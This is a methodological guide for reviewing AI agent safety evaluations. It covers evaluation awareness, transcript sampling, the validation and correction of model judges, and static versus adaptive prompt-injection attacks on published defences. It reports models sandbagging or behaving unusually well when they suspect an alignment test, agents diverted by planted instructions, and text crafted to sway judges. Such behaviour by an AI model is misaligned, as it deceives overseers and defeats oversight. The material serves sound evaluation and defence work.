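In Apollo Research's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 had an incentive to score below 50% on a set of questions but answered 99.6% correctly. According to OpenAI's report, it was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this type. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* had found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities. But in 52% of the GPT-5.5 samples with the incentive, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive. In some samples, the model identified the test as a sandbagging test.

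GPT-5.5 may have little tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised the test, in which case it might act differently if the incentive were real. The 0% figure suggests that the incentive itself revealed that it was a test.

In the published figures, only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all of those came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, accuracy on those samples would still be about 99.2% (1 − 0.4/48). Awareness that the model expressed therefore can't account for the good result, though unexpressed awareness still could.

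A drop in how often a model expresses awareness of being tested is hard to interpret. Apollo found such awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the newer model may be less aware, or that its awareness may be less visible. The earlier report gave 22.1% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, so figures from different reports may not be comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol also often guessed a test's purpose wrongly, and in one sandbagging assessment it was completely mistaken in about 70% of samples. When a model adapts to the wrong test, both high and low scores can be hard to interpret.

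#### Measuring awareness that the model doesn't express

One alternative is to ask models directly whether a transcript comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

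This measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The result also depends on the method. Questions that worked well on one model performed close to chance on others, and 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the real-use transcripts. Testers can run the same procedure on their own benchmark if it works with Inspect, AISI's open evaluation software, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for the result.

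Making tests more realistic should make models less likely to recognise them as tests, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's own use of a coding agent and reran them in its test software. If a model identifies these reruns as tests, something in the software is the cause. If it suspects only the scenarios that offer a chance of sabotage, it is probably reacting to the task itself. Suspicion caused by the task may be unavoidable, because models rarely face some high-stakes situations outside tests.

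Researchers can also test whether awareness changes behaviour. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took 2,419 samples in which two older models had underperformed, and replaced the reasoning in each with reasoning from a normal run. If the original reasoning mentioned underperforming and the swap restored the right answer, the stated intention had probably caused the error. Other studies, which Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues review, altered the internal activity associated with awareness and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. This evidence is more direct, but gathering it requires access to the model's internals, which few outside evaluators have.

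#### Which way awareness biases the result

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish two beliefs that can affect a model's test results. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if real people could get hurt, so the test may overstate the risk. The test may understate the risk if the model thinks someone is checking its alignment, because it may then behave unusually well. The paper leaves GPT-6 Astra out of some comparisons because that model suspected a simulation too often, and it attributes part of Claude Opus 5.5's good result to the model's suspicion of an alignment test.

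A reviewer shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model called the situation a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, since some models also believe they are in a simulation during real use. A reviewer should be more cautious about good behaviour from a model that suspects an alignment test. It shows that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is checking, but most developers want to make a broader claim.

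### Reading a sample of transcripts

Most of these explanations leave evidence that a reader can find. OpenAI recommends reviewing samples at every assessment and reporting how any confirmed problems changed the score.

Suppose the office assistant paid the attacker in 12 of 600 attacked runs, a failure rate of 2%. The reviewer should read all 12, then a random sample of the 588 runs scored as safe. If a problem affects a share *p* of those 588 runs, the chance that *n* random transcripts contain no example of it is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the problem affects 5% of them, the chance that a sample of 60 contains no example is less than 5%.

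The reviewer should also read a second batch of runs chosen for suspicious features, such as very short length, tool errors, hitting a limit, or reasoning that mentions a test. This batch helps find faults, but the reviewer must exclude it from any estimate of how common faults are.

For each transcript, the reader should record:

- the run's identifier, model version, harness and budget
- whether the agent read the attack or had a real opportunity to do harm
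- the first step towards harm, if there was one
- why the harm did not occur: resistance, general refusal, inability, a tool fault, a budget limit or unclear
- whether the agent completed the user's task
- any mention of a test, whether the agent suspected a simulation or an alignment check, and whether this came before the key decision
- whether the reader saw the full reasoning, a summary or none

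AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models, so OpenAI advises caution about comparisons between them that rely on reasoning.

Suppose the 60 random transcripts show 33 cases of resistance, 9 of inability, 6 in which the agent never read the attack, 5 exhausted budgets, 4 general refusals and 3 unclear cases. The agent then resisted the attack, as the vendor claims, in only 55% of the "safe" runs, or about 323 of the 588. Counting only those runs and the 12 failures, the failure rate when the agent faced a real choice is roughly 3.6% (12 out of 335). This estimate is rough because the reader is judging ability from the attacked runs themselves, but it is enough to show that a claim of "under 3%" needs proper control runs before anyone relies on it.

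### Questions for the reviewer

- Could the agent have completed each harmful act, and did testers establish this in separate control runs?
- Does the attack success rate count diverted agents or completed attacks?
- What are the benign utility, the utility under attack and the over-refusal rate, on tasks of similar difficulty?
- If there is a joint score, can you see the four counts behind it?
- How many runs ended in a tool error, a format error or an exhausted budget, and how did the scorer treat them?
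- For a claim that a model cannot do something, had performance levelled off, and did testers use a version that refuses less?
- How often did the agent suspect a test, of which kind, and how did it behave when it showed no suspicion?
- Who read the transcripts, how did they choose them, and what share of the "safe" runs showed actual resistance?

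## Scoring rules and the validation of model judges

Nobody reads most of the transcripts in a large evaluation, so the failure rate depends on an automated scorer. A reviewer should describe the harmful event in one sentence before looking at the rule meant to detect it.

For the office assistant, the event was a payment to an account the supplier never gave. A rule that searches the mock bank's records for the attacker's account number misses a payment to a second account that the attacker names in a later email, and perhaps one scheduled for next week. The testers must also decide whether to count a payment that the £500 limit blocks. They should if the claim is about the agent's behaviour, but not if it is about money lost.

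### What each type of scorer misses

| Scorer | How it would check the office assistant | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | Searches the bank's records for a payment to an unapproved account | Misses blocked attempts and harm that leaves no record, such as reading a private file |
| Action check | Searches the log of tool calls for such a payment | Misses the same harm by a route nobody listed, such as a script |
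| Text match | Searches the agent's messages for the attacker's account number | Misses silent payments and counts a warning that quotes the number |
| Human with a rubric | Reads the transcript and answers set questions | Is slow, and people disagree on borderline cases |
| Judge | Answers the same questions | Makes errors that vary with the harm and the tested model |

Zhu and colleagues give checks for several of these scorers. A final-state check should accept every state that success could produce and also cover parts of the environment unrelated to the task. A text match should handle negation, so that "I did not pay account 4417" doesn't count as a payment. They found that faults in text matching led WebArena to overstate agents' performance by 5.2%.

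Fixed scoring rules are usually precise but miss many successes. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared expert labels for 1,302 web-agent runs with the results from the benchmarks' own rules and from 12 model judges. The rules were correct for 83.8% of the runs they marked as successes, but caught only 55.9% of all successes. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, caught 83.1% of successes and was correct for 69.8% of the runs it marked as successes. These runs tested ability, but a rule that missed the same share of successes in an attack test would miss almost half the successful attacks.

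A hybrid scorer uses fixed rules for events that leave a clear record and a model judge for the rest, and people settle conflicts between the two. It is worth the extra work when the claim covers harm that can't be written as a rule, such as misleading a customer. If the only harm is a transfer recorded in one database, adding a judge may make the score less accurate. When a run counts as unsafe if either scorer flags it, the score includes all the judge's false alarms, even if the rule alone would have been exact.

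The testers also have to connect the judge to the reported number. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, and the automated release gate flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, and 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming orders. Its scoring form offered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it marked 113 of those 114 under brand voice. In one of these, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order regardless. The gate did not use the judge's scores. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

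This is one company's study of its own product, but any scoring pipeline could have the same fault. A reviewer can test for it by tracing one known failure from the transcript through the judge's form to the headline rate.

### Why high agreement can hide a poor judge

Suppose a judge has a *sensitivity* of 0.80, meaning that it flags 80% of truly unsafe runs, and a *specificity* of 0.95, meaning that it passes 95% of truly safe ones. If 1% of 10,000 runs are unsafe, the expected counts are:

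| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.75% of the runs, almost six times the true rate, and only 80 of its 575 flags (14%) are correct. Its verdict is still correct in about 95% of runs, but a judge that called every run safe would be correct in 99%.

In Lù and colleagues' tests, a judge built on GPT-4o mini found 70.8% of the runs in which an agent risked unwanted side effects, but only 7.2% of the runs it flagged for side effects were flagged correctly.

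Cohen's *kappa* adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two labellers would reach if each kept their own rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned the labels at random. In the example it is about 0.934, which gives a kappa of 0.22. On a sample with equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.75. Readers therefore can't interpret a kappa without knowing the share of unsafe runs in the sample.

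Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to using kappa for judges at all, because it measures consistency between labellers and not accuracy against the truth. They make a similar complaint about F1, R-Judge's headline score, which can be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe transcripts flagged, FP the number of safe ones flagged, and FN the number of unsafe ones missed. Correctly passed safe transcripts don't appear in the formula. That is why the program that always answers "unsafe" could beat five real models in the reruns by Wang and colleagues. It scored 0.690, and those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57. The model that was best at recognising safe transcripts, o3-mini, scored only 0.702. Adding unsafe transcripts to the test would raise the program's score further, to 0.947 if nine in ten were unsafe.

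*Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The program that always answers "unsafe" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing. So does a program that always answers "safe". Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge to compare models, because a judge shrinks the true difference between two models by a factor that depends only on its sensitivity and specificity:

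observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With the judge above, a true gap of 4 percentage points appears as 3. The factor is called *Youden's J*. Balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1)/2, so ranking judges by either measure gives the same order.

The choice of measure can change which judge scores higher. On one set with 8.3% violations, Collot and colleagues compared a judge with sensitivity 0.76 and specificity 0.85 against one with 0.57 and 0.92. The second scored higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which doesn't suit every purpose. A team searching for rare, severe failures should probably accept more false alarms to get higher sensitivity. Reviewers should ask for both sensitivity and specificity.

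### How to validate a judge

The basic procedure is to compare the judge with people on a sample of the runs it scored:

1. Fix the judge's model version, prompt and scoring form, and decide which parts of the transcript it sees.
2. Draw a random sample of runs and add extra ones that the judge flagged. Record how likely each run was to be chosen.
3. Have at least two people label every sampled run without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the tested model's name.
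4. Settle disagreements by a rule written in advance, such as a third labeller's decision, and report how often it was needed.
5. Reweight the sample to match the full set of runs, then calculate sensitivity and specificity for each risk category and each tested model.
6. Run the judge again on the same transcripts to see how often it contradicts itself.

The sample includes extra flagged runs because unsafe runs are rare. A random sample of 600 from the 10,000 runs above would contain only about six unsafe ones. Suppose the testers instead draw 424 runs at random, 24 of which the judge flagged, and add 176 more flagged runs. Labellers find 28 unsafe runs among the 200 flagged and one among the 400 the judge passed.

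The judge caught 28 of the 29 unsafe runs in the sample, an unweighted sensitivity of 0.97. But each flagged run in the sample represents 2.9 flagged runs in the full set (575/200), and each passed run represents 23.6 (9,425/400). Reweighting gives an estimated 80.5 unsafe runs caught and 23.6 missed, a sensitivity of 0.77. It also raises the specificity from 0.70 to 0.95.

The 0.77 estimate depends heavily on a single missed run. If the labellers had found two missed runs, the estimate would be 0.63, and if they had found none, it would be 1. Testers who need a precise estimate of sensitivity should label many more passed runs, or use a second scorer to pick out suspicious ones and reweight for that selection too. They can also add transcripts from an agent scripted to obey every attack, though these may be easier to judge than real failures.

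Published validations often leave out part of this procedure. *DailySafe* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5's safety verdicts with manual ones on 300 randomly chosen interactions and found 89.7% agreement, after people had inspected the disagreements case by case. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to raise agreement, because nobody rechecks cases where the judge and the human made the same mistake. Readers also can't work out from the 89.7% how many unsafe runs the judge missed.

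*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) had three people score 300 agent trajectories and reports 92.3% agreement between its judge and the human majority, with a weighted kappa of 0.817. The researchers refined the judge's prompt on 50 difficult trajectories beforehand. A reviewer should ask whether any of those 50 were among the 300, since a judge will look better on cases used to refine its prompt.

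Human labels also contain errors, so a report should state how well the labellers agreed with each other. When a second expert relabelled some of the runs in AgentRewardBench, the two experts agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of them. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of chat responses and written reasoning, judges' scores correlated with human scores slightly better than human scores correlated with each other (0.82 against 0.78 for final responses). If people agree in only 80% of cases, the event being labelled probably needs a clearer definition before anyone validates a judge.

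*SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests how reliably agents follow written instructions for a skill, reports a good validation result for its model judge. The judge disagreed with a human about as often as two runs of the judge disagreed with each other. On 941 decisions, the two runs differed from the human 3.6% and 3.4% of the time, and from each other 3.3% of the time.

### Accuracy by risk category and tested model

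One pair of figures for the whole evaluation can hide large differences in how well a judge detects each kind of misbehaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators labelled 200 runs by coding agents. The model judges agreed closely with the annotators on whether an agent had read forbidden files, damaged its environment or used up resources. The judges did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action across a long log. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge was weakest on faults that could be found only by comparing several turns.

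A judge can also be less accurate on one version of an agent than on another. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested whether memory makes agents less safe, and a human labeller checked the judge on 855 pairs of responses, one without memory and one with it. The counts give the following figures:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the human | 9.7% | 20.7% |
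| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Memory raised the unsafe rate by 11 percentage points on the human's labels and by 20 on the judge's. Both sets of labels show an increase, but false alarms account for almost half of the judge's 20 points. Since there was only one human labeller, some of those false alarms may be the human's mistakes.

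Small samples can't reliably show such differences. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a kappa of 0.72 for its judge on GPT-4o's runs and 0.82 on Qwen3-235B's, but with 25 cases per model, chance could easily explain the gap.

### Correcting the observed rate

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can partly undo their effect. The judge's flags consist of unsafe runs it caught and safe runs it wrongly flagged:

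observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95 flags 10% of runs, the corrected rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. If it flags 5.75%, the corrected rate is the original 1%.

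Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction still works when the labelled set and the test set have different shares of unsafe runs. Testers can therefore collect extra unsafe runs to measure sensitivity. But the judge's error rates must be the same in both sets, and often they aren't. For example, applying the error rates from the responses without memory to the responses with memory gives a corrected unsafe rate of 32%, while the human found 21%.

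Correcting a judge's verdicts with the same error rates for every model can rank the models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with one set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (*J* = 0.38).

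The correction also breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) makes avoiding this an explicit condition of the method. With *J* at 0.05, a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points. In the extreme case, the coffee agent's gate flagged nothing and caught none of the 23 defects, so the formula gives 0/0 if the gate also raised no false alarms. A negative result, such as −2.7% when the judge above flags 3% of runs, may be due to chance or to a specificity that is wrong for these runs.

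#### Uncertainty about the judge

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels, so the interval around the corrected rate has to include their uncertainty. Leaving aside Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval extends in each direction by

1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

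where *p* is the observed rate in *n* runs, *t* is the corrected rate, *s* is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ unsafe runs, and *c* is the specificity measured on *m*₀ safe runs.

Suppose the judge flagged 10% of 600 runs, and the testers measured its accuracy on 50 unsafe and 200 safe runs. The corrected rate is 6.7%, give or take 5.0 points. If the testers treated the judge's error rates as exact, they would report 6.7%, give or take 3.2 points, and could conclude without enough evidence that the true rate was below 10%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because most runs are safe and an error in the false-alarm rate affects all the safe runs.

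Testers can get the same kind of interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge that compared reviews of scientific papers. The study resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and then applying the correction. For an agent evaluation, testers would resample tasks instead of papers.

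With this judge, using the human labels directly would be better. If people labelled 250 randomly chosen runs and found 6.7% unsafe, the margin of error would be about 3.1 points. Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Corrected judging is most likely to help when the judge is very accurate and unsafe runs are common.

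Fiedler favours PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

estimate = human rate in labelled runs + λ × (judge's rate in all runs − judge's rate in labelled runs)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so a poor judge has little effect on the result. The method needs fresh labels for every tested model. It was still not fully reliable in the biology comparison, where it got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size.

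If the testers haven't validated the judge, even a precise rate is inconclusive. The reviewer can still have people read the flagged runs. Any failures they confirm are real, whatever the judge's accuracy, so their count is a minimum for the number of unsafe runs.

### Judges on adversarial outputs

Attacks can produce text unlike the data used to validate a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models to harmful requests, some plain and some strengthened by attacks. On a balanced subset, four specialised safety judges were right only slightly more often than chance. One judge's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

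This result probably makes judges look worse than they are over a whole evaluation, because people labelled only responses that another judge had flagged, which removed most obvious refusals. The responses were also single replies, not agent runs. But the flagged responses determine the attack success rate, so the judges' errors still matter. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms. That attack generated many responses and kept the one most likely to count as harmful.

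False alarms become more likely when a test allows repeated attempts. If the judge has a specificity of 0.95 and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails per task will appear to succeed at least once in 64% of tasks (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if the agent never pays. A person should therefore confirm at least one success for each task that the report counts as broken.

#### Text that sways the judge

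The transcript of a prompt-injection test contains hostile instructions, which the judge also reads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites one study in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, and another in which optimised text could make judges pass every harmful output. An agent's account of its actions may also mislead a judge, for instance if it claims to have checked the account number with the supplier.

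In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that a judge resists such input. Testers can replace the suspect text with neutral text in transcripts that people have labelled unsafe, then check whether the judge's verdict changes. For harms that leave a record, they can also show the judge only the tool calls and the final state.

#### Judges and their own model family

A judge may favour outputs from the same model or related models. *ADVERSA* (2026) cites earlier evidence of this *self-enhancement bias* and flags in its logs each round in which the judge and the tested model are the same. It also warns that a judge's safety training may conflict with its role and lead it to undercount successful jailbreaks.

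A judge may be favouring its own model family if, measured against human labels, its sensitivity is lower on that family's runs than on other models' runs. A better safety score for the family doesn't prove favouritism, because the family may really be safer. An easier check is to score the same transcripts again with a judge from another family, as SkillForgeBench did. If the ranking changes, it depends on the judge, though this doesn't show which judge is right.

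#### Changes to the judge

Providers can update a model without changing its name. If an update lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.93, the observed rate in the 1% example rises from 5.75% to 7.7%, and the agent appears less safe than before. Fiedler cites practitioners' advice to rerun a changed judge on the same human-labelled set. Testers who compare results over time should also keep the old transcripts and rescore them with the new judge, so that both sets of results come from the same judge.

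### Panels of judges

A panel can greatly reduce false alarms if its members make different mistakes. Take three judges, each with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, and let the majority decide. If their errors are independent, the panel's sensitivity is

0.80³ + 3 × 0.80² × 0.20 = 0.896

and the same calculation gives a specificity of 0.993. When 1% of runs are unsafe, about 56% of the panel's flags are right, compared with 14% for a single judge. If all three judges make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one of them and costs three times as much.

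Safety judges share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested each judge on the responses that all the other judges had misclassified. Three of the judges were only 17% to 30% accurate on these responses, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On some harmful requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

Frequent disagreement among judges is also a warning sign. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a safety patch for language models, three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses, while three coin tosses would match 25% of the time. The judges were fairly small models, and their majority vote needs checking against human labels before anyone relies on it.

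Testers should therefore validate a panel's final verdict as if it came from a single judge. They can also use disagreements within the panel to choose extra transcripts for people to read, as long as people also read a random sample of the transcripts on which the panel was unanimous.

### Questions for the reviewer

- What is the harmful event, in one sentence, and which cases would the scoring rule miss or wrongly count?
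- Does the judge's form have a category for that event, and does the category feed into the headline rate?
- Who labelled the validation sample, what could they see, and how often did they disagree?
- Did the testers reweight the sample after adding flagged runs?
- What are the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each risk category and tested model, and how many unsafe runs does each sensitivity figure rest on?
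- What would a scorer that always answers "unsafe", or always "safe", get on the headline measure?
- Is the reported rate raw or corrected, and does its interval include uncertainty about the judge?
- Could text in the transcript have swayed the judge, and does the judge belong to the same family as a tested model?
- Has the judge changed since its validation, and if there is a panel, do its members make the same mistakes?

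## Attacks that adapt to the defence

If the tasks are sound and the scorer is accurate, reviewers can tell whether the attacks in a test worked. But a real attacker whose email fails can write a different one, and many tests don't include such further attempts.

A *static attack set* is a fixed list of attacks that testers wrote without reference to the system under test. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence, within a stated budget. Suppose the office assistant's vendor trains its injection filter until it blocks all 600 planted lines in a static set. The filter may have learned to detect instructions from strangers, or only phrases that the 600 lines share. The attack success rate is 0% in both cases, but a filter that detects only those phrases may block nothing once the attacker rewords the line.

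### A simple filter and four benchmarks

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed a language model called the Sanitizer between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer reads each tool's output alongside the user's request and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction before the agent sees it. They tested it on AgentDojo, InjecAgent, τ-bench (with data-theft attacks added) and Agent Security Bench, another prompt-injection benchmark.

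| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with filter | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 67.5% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

(For Agent Security Bench, the paper's summary table prints utility figures in the attack column for the undefended agent. The 67.5% comes from its detailed results.)

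On AgentDojo, the filter reduced benign utility by nine percentage points, or by 15 using the 67.7% figure in the paper's appendix. Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but the 16.3% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench contradicts this. They blame the remaining successes on the benchmark's scoring rule, which counts any call to a designated attack tool as a successful attack, even when the tool does something harmless.

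They found other flaws in the benchmarks:

- Agent Security Bench adds the attack tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them. When GPT-4o could choose freely, attack success fell from about 70% to 9.25%.
- The same benchmark measures utility by which tools the agent called, so a Llama model that called every tool got full marks.
- In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, and nobody could then complete the task. Repairing these tasks and some rigid scoring rules raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.
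- InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, and its "enhanced" attacks succeed less often than its basic ones, perhaps because they look more obviously malicious.

After many tries, Bhagwatkar and colleagues got an attack past their own filter on one of AgentDojo's travel tasks. They later built a three-stage test whose last stage revises attacks using feedback. In that stage the filter had what they call non-trivial failures, although it held up better than PromptArmor, a competing defence. Their results support the claim that a simple filter stops the attacks in these benchmarks. They don't claim that the filter is unbeatable, and they conclude that the benchmarks need stronger attacks.

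### What adaptive testing did to published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to break it, from automated search to human attackers, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For Meta-SecAlign, the rate was 2% under AgentDojo's stock attacks and 96% under adaptive attacks.

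The table gives some of their results for automated search on 80 AgentDojo cases.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (a classifier that flags injections) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (another such classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
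| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a vendor could have added any filter and reported a 0% attack success rate. Under the adaptive attacks, PromptGuard made no difference to GPT-5 Mini, while Spotlighting and PIGuard prevented about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, PIGuard also cut the Gemini agent's benign utility from 74% to 39%.

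Later studies found the same pattern with weaker attackers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that has a small budget and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, PIGuard blocked every static attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Attacks succeeded most often when the user asked the agent to take whatever action the content called for, such as doing whatever an email requires.

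Results from fixed attacks can also rank systems in the wrong order. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks, starting from a fixed attack for each task and allowing up to 64 attempts. The fixed attacks succeeded on 0.59% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5, so Kimi K2 looked safer. After adaptation, the attacks succeeded on 95.4% of tasks against Kimi K2 and 30.7% against Sonnet 5.

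A gap between static and adaptive attack success rates is only meaningful if both rates cover the same cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50.0% against defences with low static rates. But it measured the static rates on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on 40 that it describes as a vulnerable subset, so the choice of cases may account for part of the increase.

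### Defences enforced outside the model

Some newer defences don't try to recognise malicious text. Progent, for example, uses a program to block any tool call that breaks a set of rules. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues warned in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) that developers had validated defences of this kind only on static benchmarks, as they had the filters that later failed. The warning is slightly overstated, because the body of the paper acknowledges that Progent's developers ran their own adaptive tests. It finds that no independent test has applied one protocol to all these systems.

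Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small test of Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open model. Stock attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded in 2.6%. An adaptive attack that does worse than a stock one is probably a poor attack, so a reviewer should use the higher rate. In one of the three task suites, no attacks succeeded even without a defence, so that suite provides no evidence about Progent. Across the other two, stock attacks succeeded in about 39% of cases without Progent and 6% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded in about 4%. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The study is not peer-reviewed, and its authors' company builds tools of this type.

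Ma and colleagues provide better evidence for Progent. Five of the defences they tested kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent also withstood the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL, which fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted content, because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases. They point out that such defences suit only some tasks. Enforcement outside the model looks more promising than filtering, but few strong attackers have tested it.

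### When a static set is the right tool

A static set works well as a *regression test*, which checks that an update hasn't undone earlier protection. The vendor can rerun the 600 planted lines after every change to the office assistant, without hiring an attacker. If a line that used to fail now succeeds, some of that protection has broken.

A static test can be enough to reject a claim. If stock attacks succeed in 30% of cases, the reviewer can reject a claimed attack success rate of under 2% without running an adaptive test.

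A fixed list of attacks is also useful for comparing systems under equal conditions because, like a standard harness, it rules out unequal tuning. The attacks must succeed reasonably often against undefended systems, or every system will score close to zero. The conclusion must also be limited to the attacks on the list, as the reversal between Kimi K2 and Sonnet 5 shows.

*RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, handles this well. It tried an automated adaptive attacker, but in most configurations the attacker never had a success to learn from. The paper does not count this as robustness and limits its claim to static attacks.

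### Judging the attacker

An attack that a report calls "adaptive" may still be weak. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers gave an attacker model ten turns to jailbreak a target and told it the result after each turn. It did no better than repeating its opening attempt ten times. A reviewer should ask for that comparison and for details about the attacker.

Testers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works if the vendor has published the design or a former employee could reveal it. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded against the MELON defence on a Llama model in 76% of cases with no information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with full details.

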